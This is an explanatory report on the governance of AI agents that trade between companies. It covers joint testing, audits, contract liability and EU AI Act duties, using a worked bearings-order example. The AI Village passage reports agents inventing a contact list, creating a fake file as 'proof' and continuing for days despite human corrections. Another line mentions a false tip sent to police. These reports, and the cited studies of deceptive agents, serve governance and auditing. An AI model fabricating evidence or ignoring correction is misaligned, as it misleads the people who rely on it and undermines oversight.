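Suppose the buying agent sends an order again if it gets no confirmation within ten minutes. It passed every test the manufacturer ran, but the simulated supplier in those tests always replied within one minute, so the agent never sent an order twice. The supplier's selling agent also passed every test, with simulated customers that sent each order only once.

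On the day of the real order, the supplier's warehouse takes 25 minutes to confirm the stock. The buying agent sends the order at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, each time with a new message ID. The selling agent treats these as three orders and confirms them all at 9:25. The manufacturer has bought 12,000 bearings for €88,200, although each order of €29,400 was within the agent's €30,000 limit.

Certifying each agent under AIUC-1 might not have revealed this fault, because it appears only when the two agents interact. Certifying both companies under ISO/IEC 42001 might not have helped either, since each company followed a reasonable procedure for testing its own software.

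Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1 makes it mandatory to log an agent's chain of actions. Such a log would help an auditor afterwards. But they note that AIUC-1 discusses a shared, tamper-evident log for different principals within one organisation, so they extend the idea themselves to cover several companies.

Agents failed together in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents based on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

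One organisation ran the whole experiment, and the models are long out of date. A test of o3 alone might also have caught the invention, but it wouldn't have shown how an empty file could convince the other agents. Such failures seem to be common. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

### Joint tests and simulated counterparties

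The most direct remedy is to test the agents together. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shared governance framework could require joint tests and provide a sandbox, a closed test environment where a mistaken order ships no real goods. The companies would start with few agents and few permitted actions, add more as their confidence grows, and share the results.

The testers would also introduce faults deliberately. They might switch off an agent, delay a reply or corrupt a message, then measure whether the other agents contain the problem or make it worse. A 25-minute delay in the warehouse's reply would have exposed the triple order on the first attempt.

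Other faults take longer to find because agents can behave differently in repeated runs from the same starting point. If a fault affects 2% of orders, an auditor who runs 50 independent trial orders has a 36% chance of missing it. With 150 orders, the chance falls to about 5%.

A manufacturer with 20 suppliers that each use ten carriers has up to 200 three-company chains to test, which adds to the cost. Any company can change the result by updating its agent. The number of competing agents can also change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same slots. A manufacturer could limit joint tests to its largest suppliers and repeat them after each major update.

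If a supplier refuses to take part, or the manufacturer doesn't know yet who its suppliers will be, the manufacturer can simulate their agents. The cheapest option is to give a copy of its own buying agent a seller's instructions. Reid and colleagues consider simulation less reliable than a joint test, because the result depends on the manufacturer's assumptions about how other companies build their agents.

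A copy would also tend to share the original's blind spots, and using a different model only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the triple-order case, a slow simulated supplier would have shown the manufacturer that its agent repeats orders, but not how the real selling agent treats the repeats.

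Simulations are more useful for testing how an agent handles a hostile counterparty. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a group of debating agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Both results are good reasons to test a buying agent against dishonest sellers, but games and debates can't predict how the agent would handle a real dishonest seller.

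Joint testing between companies is at an earlier stage. Reid and colleagues point to Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA, as an example of work on environments where agents compete and collaborate. For simulated counterparties, they cite research with the simulation tool Concordia. They give no results from either, and they say that creating a permanent test environment that different organisations can enter is still an open problem.

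Companies may hesitate to join a joint test because a realistic one could expose their customers' data. A 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, suggests a way to avoid this. Thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The banks weren't testing each other's agents, but companies that do could similarly share a list of failures and keep the underlying orders private.

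### What vendors publish about their agents

A manufacturer without an auditor has to rely on what vendors publish, which is often very little. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results, protections and known incidents:

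| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Enterprise agents had the largest gap, and they are also the most likely to deal with other companies' agents. All six agents in the index that supported A2A were enterprise products.

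Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents. They found documented outside tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Compliance certificates were much more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance standards. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, come with several certifications, and an outside firm tried to break into the system. But HubSpot published neither the firm's methods nor its results.

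A blank entry in the AI Agent Index doesn't prove that a vendor did no testing. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, and a vendor may show its results to customers in confidence. The researchers did give the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also predates the products launched in 2026.

Even a cooperative vendor may be unable to show an auditor everything. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot provides the platform, and the customer sets up the agent. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. If the supplier's selling agent ran on a platform like this, an auditor might need evidence from the supplier, the platform provider and the model developer.

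### How much an auditor may see

An auditor investigating the selling agent would want its logs, instructions and settings, and a list of past incidents. The supplier has good reasons to withhold some of these. The instructions may contain pricing rules that would help a competitor, a list of security weaknesses would help an attacker, and the logs contain other customers' orders.

An auditor can sometimes detect what a selling agent is doing without reading its pricing rules. Suppose a manufacturer suspects that the agent charges more when a customer seems desperate. The auditor could send 100 pairs of requests that are identical except that one in each pair mentions a stopped production line. If the urgent requests consistently get higher quotes, the auditor has found the practice.

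Tests from outside work less well for rare or hidden behaviour. A single example can show that an agent is able to do something harmful, but Reid and colleagues warn that no test can rule out an ability that the other company has a reason to conceal. An agent that behaves well in a sandbox may also act differently in a real negotiation, where the incentives differ. Auditors can partly make up for these limits by using incident records and logs from normal use.

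Reviews of AI developers offer some evidence of how much access matters. As the previous section described, Anthropic discovered one of its security incidents only because it was gathering transcripts for METR, so the outside review was useful before METR had read anything.

METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with a different level of access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

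METR had much more information for its November review, because Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show whether the fuller access changed METR's conclusions.

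Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November review. METR could disclose the removal and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR had published a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The same arrangement would suit the supplier. The manufacturer wouldn't see the pricing rules, but it would know whether the auditor's conclusion depended on them.

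Good access doesn't make an auditor independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to SE Gyges, METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

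The point about authority is hard to rebut, because a reviewer who needs the company's permission can lose it after an unwelcome finding. The social ties give more reason to doubt METR's reassurances than to doubt its criticisms. After the article appeared in September, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on the early-warning threshold.

The three companies in the bearings order could avoid some of these problems by choosing an auditor together, splitting the fee and agreeing that none of them can end the audit alone. The auditor would read all three companies' logs but publish only its findings, the agent versions tested, the dates, and a list of anything a company refused to show. If the carrier withheld its logs, for example, the manufacturer would know that the auditor hadn't checked what happened after the bearings left the warehouse.

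## Who is responsible when something goes wrong, and what should the companies agree in advance?

In the triple-order example, the manufacturer wanted 4,000 bearings for €29,400, but its buying agent ordered 12,000 for €88,200. Nobody at the manufacturer approved the two extra orders, and nobody at the supplier read them before the selling agent confirmed them. If the supplier insists on full payment, the manufacturer will want to know whether it must pay and whether it can recover the money from someone else.

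### When an agent's deal binds its principal

In the United States, the manufacturer probably couldn't escape the contract just because no person reviewed it. The law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that, under section 14 of the act, two parties' automated systems can form a contract without human review. A 2024 United Nations model law applies the same principle to cross-border trade, but it has force only in countries that enact it. EU countries mostly apply their own national contract law.

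UETA lets individuals cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) adds that companies can't remove this right by contract. Because the right belongs to individuals, it would help a shopper more than a manufacturer. The manufacturer's better argument may be that the supplier should have recognised three identical orders in 20 minutes as a mistake.

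The manufacturer could also argue that its agent had no authority to order 12,000 bearings. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal has granted, from apparent authority, which the principal's conduct has led the other side to reasonably believe was granted. The Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026) describes a recent English case, Ion Surety v Shapoorji Pallonji, in which a company argued that an employee had no authority to sign a promise to cover another firm's losses. The court found that the employee had actual authority, and that apparent authority would have bound the company anyway. The case involved a human signatory, but it suggests that a spending limit stored only in the manufacturer's systems may not protect the manufacturer.

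A limit that the supplier can see should help more. If the agent's token allows €30,000 in total, the supplier can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could spend €88,200. If the token allows €30,000 per order, it supports the supplier's case, because each of the three orders was within the limit.

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of a standard summary of US agency law, argues that software can't be an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else and can be liable for losses, whereas an AI agent is a tool. DeMott still thinks apparent authority could help courts hold a company liable when it presents such a tool to outsiders. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) replies that courts may not need the concept, since a company is responsible for its tools anyway. Mik also doubts that it fits a deal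 between two AI agents, because apparent authority depends on what the other side believed. On either view, the manufacturer is responsible for its buying agent.

If a court treated the software as a legal agent, it might also treat the manufacturer as knowing every line its buying agent had read, because the law often assumes that a principal knows whatever its agent knows. DeMott thinks this could simplify lawsuits. Mik is more cautious, because it is difficult to establish what a neural network "knows".

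The best-known ruling so far concerns a chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

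The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned computer intrusion, so it doesn't decide when an agent can accept a contract. According to the Infobae opinion article *¿Quién pone las reglas del comercio agéntico?* (November 2026), no court has yet decided whether an agent that automatically processes a page of terms has consented to them.

The manufacturer could also make its position worse after the order by keeping and using all 12,000 bearings. A court may then find that it accepted the deal, which lawyers call ratification. According to Infobae, a company can then be bound by the whole agreement, including clauses it never saw. The manufacturer should therefore object immediately and leave the extra 8,000 bearings unused.

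### Who pays for the damage

If the manufacturer has to pay, it may try to recover the money from the companies behind the technology. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the model's provider and the agent's provider can be separate companies with separate duties under the EU AI Act. Several companies might share responsibility for a bad order:

| Company | Why it might be liable | What makes a claim difficult |
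|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Its agent made the deal, or its staff supervised the agent badly | Very little, if the claim is for the price of the goods |
| Agent vendor | It sold an agent that repeats orders without checking for a reply | The contract may cap its liability or exclude lost profits |
| Model developer | A fault in the model caused the mistake | The manufacturer may have no contract with it, and the fault is hard to trace |
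| Platform | Its software duplicated or misdirected the order | Its terms of use may leave losses with the user |

Vendors and service providers often have enough bargaining power to make their customers bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its clients bear losses caused by their own AI agents.

The manufacturer might instead claim that a vendor was careless. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that such claims will become easier as cyber incidents by AI agents come to be seen as foreseeable, because companies are expected to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable incidents. The same reasoning could count against a manufacturer that never tested its agent with a slow supplier.

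The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but it won't help in the bearings case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the new directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, although courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when a company fails to disclose evidence.

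Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive covers importers, firms that sell a product under their own brand, and firms that substantially modify a product and put it back on the market. An online platform can be liable if it presents a product in a way that leads consumers to think the platform itself supplied it. A firm that sells another company's agent under its own logo could therefore face claims over defects it didn't create.

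However, only people can claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), because Article 1 limits it to damage suffered by "natural persons". A European Parliament summary lists the types of damage as death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The manufacturer can't use the directive to recover €88,200 or the cost of an idle pump line. But if a defective shipping agent entered a false weight and the overloaded truck injured a cyclist, the cyclist could claim from the agent's vendor without proving that the vendor was careless.

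Some national laws may not be ready by the deadline. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not published a draft law, although its government said it would meet the deadline. In October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting on similar rules until 14 January 2027.

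The EU has no equivalent law for companies' financial losses. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split. Italy has issued its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, it lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from liability insurers.

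For now, a company's best chance of recovering such a loss is usually a contract or an insurance policy. Since May 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered cover through the start-up Armilla for court claims by customers or third parties harmed by an AI product that performs badly.

### Is ordinary law enough?

DeMott's argument suggests that courts don't need a new theory for AI agents. If the agent is a tool, the company that uses it is responsible for the result, as it would be with an automatic ordering system. Even the American Arbitration Association, which wants new legal infrastructure for agents, accepts in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that contract law has long accommodated automated contracts.

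Bridget McCormack, who then led the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman are less confident. They argue that courts will apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results, according to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* The AAA has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells dispute resolution. But Mondaq's *Consumer Finance Monitor Podcast* reports specific concerns that don't depend on that interest, such as irreversible payments and errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions.

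Suppose an update makes the supplier's selling agent promise free freight by mistake. A human salesperson might make that promise to five customers before a manager notices. Copies of the agent could promise it to 300 customers overnight, and at €1,900 per customer the supplier would owe €570,000. Existing law can decide each claim, probably in the customer's favour, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

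Unknown counterparties cause more trouble, because a supplier that can't identify the company behind a delivery agent may have a strong claim but not know whom to sue. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent problems of contract formation are really problems of identity and authority. That seems right for the bearings order, where the contract rules are fairly clear but the carrier may not know who authorised the truck.

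PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a more radical proposal for a type of company whose daily business an AI agent would manage under close regulatory supervision. This could give an otherwise ownerless agent a legal identity, though a successful claim against the company would be worth little if it had no money. The proposal would change nothing for the bearings order, because each agent already has an ordinary company behind it.

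Ordinary law seems adequate for deciding which of two known firms should pay. It is much worse at preventing repeated mistakes, and it can't identify a hidden operator. Firms that know each other can reduce the number of mistakes and make disputes easier to settle by agreeing on rules before their agents trade.

### What the firms should agree

The manufacturer and the supplier could include these terms in their contract. The periods are only illustrations:

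| Term | What the firms could write | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Each firm names a person and a deputy for every agent | Somebody with authority must be reachable when an agent has to stop |
| Standards of conduct | Agents may not lie about stock or repeat an order without checking the first | Developers can build agents to the rules, and an arbitrator can tell if an agent broke them |
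| Records | Each firm keeps signed records for six years and shares those on a disputed order within five days | A firm may be tempted to discard its records once a dispute begins |
| Notice of incidents | A firm warns the others within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause | An error at one firm may do its damage at another |
| Joint incident response | The firms agree on a contact list and a stop message, and practise using them | Working this out during an incident wastes hours |
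| Cancellation window | Either firm may withdraw free of charge for four hours | People can undo an unwanted deal before anybody ships goods |
| Dispute resolution | The contract names the arbitrator, the governing law and the evidence that counts | Each firm may otherwise insist that its own agent acted correctly |
| Data passed on | The supplier uses a drawing only for this order, deletes it afterwards and imposes the same duties on anyone who receives it | The manufacturer can't take the drawing back |

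Reid and colleagues recommend versions of most of these terms. They ask for a verifiable principal behind each agent, which tells the supplier whom to sue. A named person is more useful while the problem is still happening, such as when the buying agent is sending repeated orders overnight.

A deadline for reporting incidents isn't enough unless firms also look for them. Under a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery, the Philadelphia police would have learned about Claude's false tip only eight days sooner, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. The contract should also state how often each firm checks its agents' records.

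To meet their duties on data, the firms need to know where the data goes. Reid and colleagues suggest that the firms jointly map which data crosses their boundaries, so that each can check the map against its own legal and contractual duties. The manufacturer might discover, for example, that the supplier's agent sends every drawing to a software company in another country.

The firms should also define how much authority each agent has. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to specify the type of transaction, the amount, the timing and how much discretion the agent has when its instructions don't cover a situation. A limit of €30,000 per week would have blocked the second order of bearings.

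The standards of conduct may not cover the next failure. In the triple-order case, both agents might have followed every rule the firms had thought of. The firms could agree in advance to split the cost of returning unwanted goods when neither broke a rule, which would probably be cheaper than arguing about fault.

The carrier hasn't signed this contract, so the supplier would need matching terms in its own contract with the carrier. Otherwise the manufacturer could cancel the bearings within four hours and the supplier might still have to pay for the truck.

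### The Legal Context Protocol

An agent that buys from a supplier it has just found has no negotiated contract to rely on. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), launched by the AAA and the technology company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026, makes the seller's terms easier for the agent to find and for either side to prove later.

A company that uses LCP puts a file named legal-context.json in a fixed folder on its web domain, much like an A2A agent card. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field, a link to a downloadable copy of the legal terms. The supplier could add optional fields:

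```json
{
  "terms": "(web address of the sales terms)",
  "atrHash": "(fingerprint of the terms)",
  "acceptanceRequired": true,
  "disputeResolution": {
    "method": "(name of the arbitration rules)",
    "jurisdiction": "Germany",
    "contact": "(email address for disputes)"
  },
  "returns": "(web address for returns)"
}
```

Before paying, the buying agent downloads the terms, computes their fingerprint and compares it with the one the supplier quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either firm can recompute the fingerprint from its copy. If the supplier had since shortened the returns period from 30 days to 10, the fingerprint of its new document wouldn't match the one in the payment record.

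LCP leaves the content of the terms to the companies. The AAA says the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. A matching fingerprint proves which document applied to the payment, but not that the buying agent interpreted it correctly or had authority to accept it. The file also can't settle which terms apply if the manufacturer sends its own standard terms with the order.

The protocol seems to suit immediate payments better than ordinary business orders. If the manufacturer pays by invoice 30 days after delivery, the fingerprint enters the payment record weeks after the agents made the deal. The firms could fix this by also putting the fingerprint in the signed order.

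Accounts differ on whether LCP can stop a bad purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The AAA describes it as an audit trail that neither slows nor blocks a deal. The AAA's description is probably more reliable because it helps run the protocol, so a manufacturer that wants a pause for approval should build one into its own agent.

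LCP's founding contributors include Google, IBM, Wayfair, UiPath and the stablecoin company Circle, along with several blockchain networks. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the specification and example software are available under an open licence, and that a neutral foundation is supposed to take over later. Neither that announcement nor National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*, from September, names a company using LCP for real transactions. A supplier could publish the basic file in minutes, but the file will have little effect until buyers' agents look for it.

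## What do current laws and official standards require?

Unlike the contract terms in the previous section, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies whether or not a company agrees to it. Its strictest requirements cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so they don't apply to an agent that buys bearings.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents fall under the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

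### Who has duties, and from when

The Act gives most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If the manufacturer buys a finished agent, the vendor is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. If the manufacturer builds an agent for its own use, the manufacturer is both provider and deployer.

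Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends on its use, not its technology. Nannini and colleagues contrast an agent that screens CVs, which has to meet every high-risk requirement, with one that summarises meeting notes, which faces only transparency rules. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including recruitment, managing workers, education, critical infrastructure and judging whether a person is creditworthy. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

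Purchasing isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A check by the supplier's agent on whether the manufacturer can pay for 4,000 bearings isn't high-risk either, because the credit category covers people, not companies. The same check on a self-employed mechanic could be high-risk.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them because technical standards were late and progress in setting up national authorities was slow. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are unfinished.

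A high-risk agent already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Some rules already apply to ordinary agents, such as the Act's ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation. AAIF, the foundation that hosts A2A and MCP, points out that since 2 August 2026 providers must also design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission has published final guidelines on this duty, which according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya include wording specifically about agents. The duty protects people, so a buying agent doesn't have to tell a selling agent that it is AI. The duty would apply if a human dispatcher at the carrier answered the selling agent's messages.

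Nannini and colleagues find a gap in EU law for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, can require such an agent to resist attackers. But they conclude that no EU law requires its maker to show in advance that the agent won't harm people in normal use. The agents in the bearings order are of this kind.

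### A hiring decision that passes through three companies

Suppose the pump manufacturer wants to hire a maintenance engineer and receives 80 applications:

1. The manufacturer's hiring agent, which it bought from a vendor, forwards the applications to a recruitment agency's agent.
2. The agency's agent, which the agency built itself, sends each cover letter to a writing-assessment company's agent.
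3. The assessment agent returns a score for each letter.
4. The agency's agent drops 60 applicants, partly because of their scores, and sends back a ranked list of 20.
5. The manufacturer's agent proposes the top five for interviews, and a human resources manager approves them.

The manager's approval probably doesn't take these agents out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May and were still a draft in November. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the draft considers how much a system influences an employment decision, even if a person formally makes it. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The assessment company therefore can't assume that its agent is exempt just because it supplies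 only a score.

Four articles of the Act matter most for this chain:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains, they should be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely.
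- Article 25 sets out when another company takes on the provider's duties. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

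Under the EU AI Act, the manufacturer is a deployer, and the agency is both the provider and the deployer of its own agent. The assessment company is the provider of a high-risk system if it offers its agent for judging job applicants. If it offers the agent only for checking marketing texts, the agency changes the agent's purpose by using it to judge applicants, and Article 25 may make the agency its provider. The agency would then have to test and document a system that it can't inspect. The assessment company would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

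Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component or service for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This is easy to arrange if the agency has a yearly subscription, but much harder if its agent finds the assessment agent in a public directory and pays for each letter, because nobody at the two companies has ever discussed terms.

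Even if every company does what the Act asks, some work may be left undone:

| Subject | What each company has to do | What no company clearly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each provider tests its own agent | Test the three agents together |
| Logs | Each deployer keeps the logs it controls | Use a common identifier or join the logs |
| Oversight | Each deployer assigns people to oversee its own agent | Check the combined effect on applicants |
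| Stopping | A deployer that suspects a serious risk stops using its agent and informs the provider and the authorities | Tell the other companies in the chain |

If each of the three agents wrongly holds back 5% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about 86% of suitable applicants get past all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). The chain therefore wrongly holds back about 14%, even though each provider could truthfully report an error rate of 5%.

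A regulator might argue that the agency put the whole chain into service when it linked its agent to the assessment agent, and so is responsible for the combined result. The same argument could apply to the manufacturer, which linked its agent to the agency's. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance that the Commission planned for 2026, including guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could settle the question.

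Different authorities may also supervise the companies' agents. Orrick explains that the July amendment put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the manufacturer's hiring agent came from OpenAI and ran on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise it. If the agency were German and rented its model from another company, the Federal Network Agency would normally supervise the agency's agent. An investigator tracing one rejected application might need help from both authorities.

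Data protection law already fills some of these gaps. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 Spain's data protection authority confirmed that a company that deploys an agent and decides why it processes personal data remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. A company further up the chain can also be responsible. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The assessment company could face a similar argument if its scores largely determined which applicants the agency dropped.

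A credit decision raises the same problems, but one more law applies. Suppose a shop's agent asks a lender's agent to finance a customer's €900 refrigerator, and the lender's agent gets a score from a credit-data company's agent. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to control the risks from their technology suppliers, partly through contracts. This gives the lender a legal reason to demand records and tests from a company that supplies its agent. It probably doesn't give the lender the same reason to demand them for the shop's agent, because the shop is a business partner rather than a technology supplier.

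### Can an agent comply if its behaviour drifts?

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour gradually changes after launch in ways that nobody can trace.

An agent may choose among documented tools in new situations, as long as the provider foresaw and tested this. But retraining the model on live data may be a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. The EU AI Act uses this term for a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

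The hardest case is unintended drift. Suppose the agency's agent keeps notes between jobs. After 200 placements, the notes show that clients often hired graduates of two universities, and the agent begins to rank those graduates higher, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

The agency assessed its agent before launch and has to ensure that the agent still meets the requirements. If the agency can't detect changes in the agent, it can't know whether the assessment still holds. According to this argument, the agent therefore fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after launch.

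This argument is convincing for an agent whose changes are untraceable, but it doesn't show how many agents are like that. The agency could save dated copies of the agent's notes, tools and rules, and run the same 200 test applications every month. If graduates of the two universities started to rise in the ranking, the agency would see it and could look for the cause in the notes. Nannini and colleagues recommend much the same combination of saved versions, continuous monitoring and thresholds for a new review.

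The Act may also be less strict than they suggest. Under Article 14, oversight measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't require a provider to detect every small change. A regulator could accept an agent with minor undetected drift if the provider had tested for the changes most likely to harm applicants.

The word "currently" is out of date, because Nannini and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply from August. Those rules have since been postponed, so the agency's agent can't break them before 2 December 2027. If the agency launches the agent before then, it may stay exempt after that date, because the exemption ends only when the agent's design changes significantly. Gradual drift arguably isn't a change in design, so the transitional rule could exempt some of the agents that most worry Nannini and colleagues.

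Drift is harder to trace when another company causes it. Suppose the assessment company updates its model, and applicants who write in a second language start to score ten points lower. The agency's saved versions would show no change, and its monthly tests would reveal the lower scores but not the reason. The agency would need a contract to require the assessment company to announce updates and keep the old version available for comparison.

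The Commission's published answer on agents doesn't cover drift. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which would be the natural place to address it.

### The European standards

The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, and technical standards are supposed to explain how. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but it may choose another way to comply.

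Only one of these standards has completed the process. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286, on the quality management that Article 17 requires of providers. The other main standards were still drafts at the last reported stage, which the prefix "prEN" indicates:

| Standard | Subject | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
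| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public consultation until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias and data quality | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

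Most of these dates come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that logging, transparency and human oversight now have separate documents. Earlier plans combined all three in prEN 18229-1.

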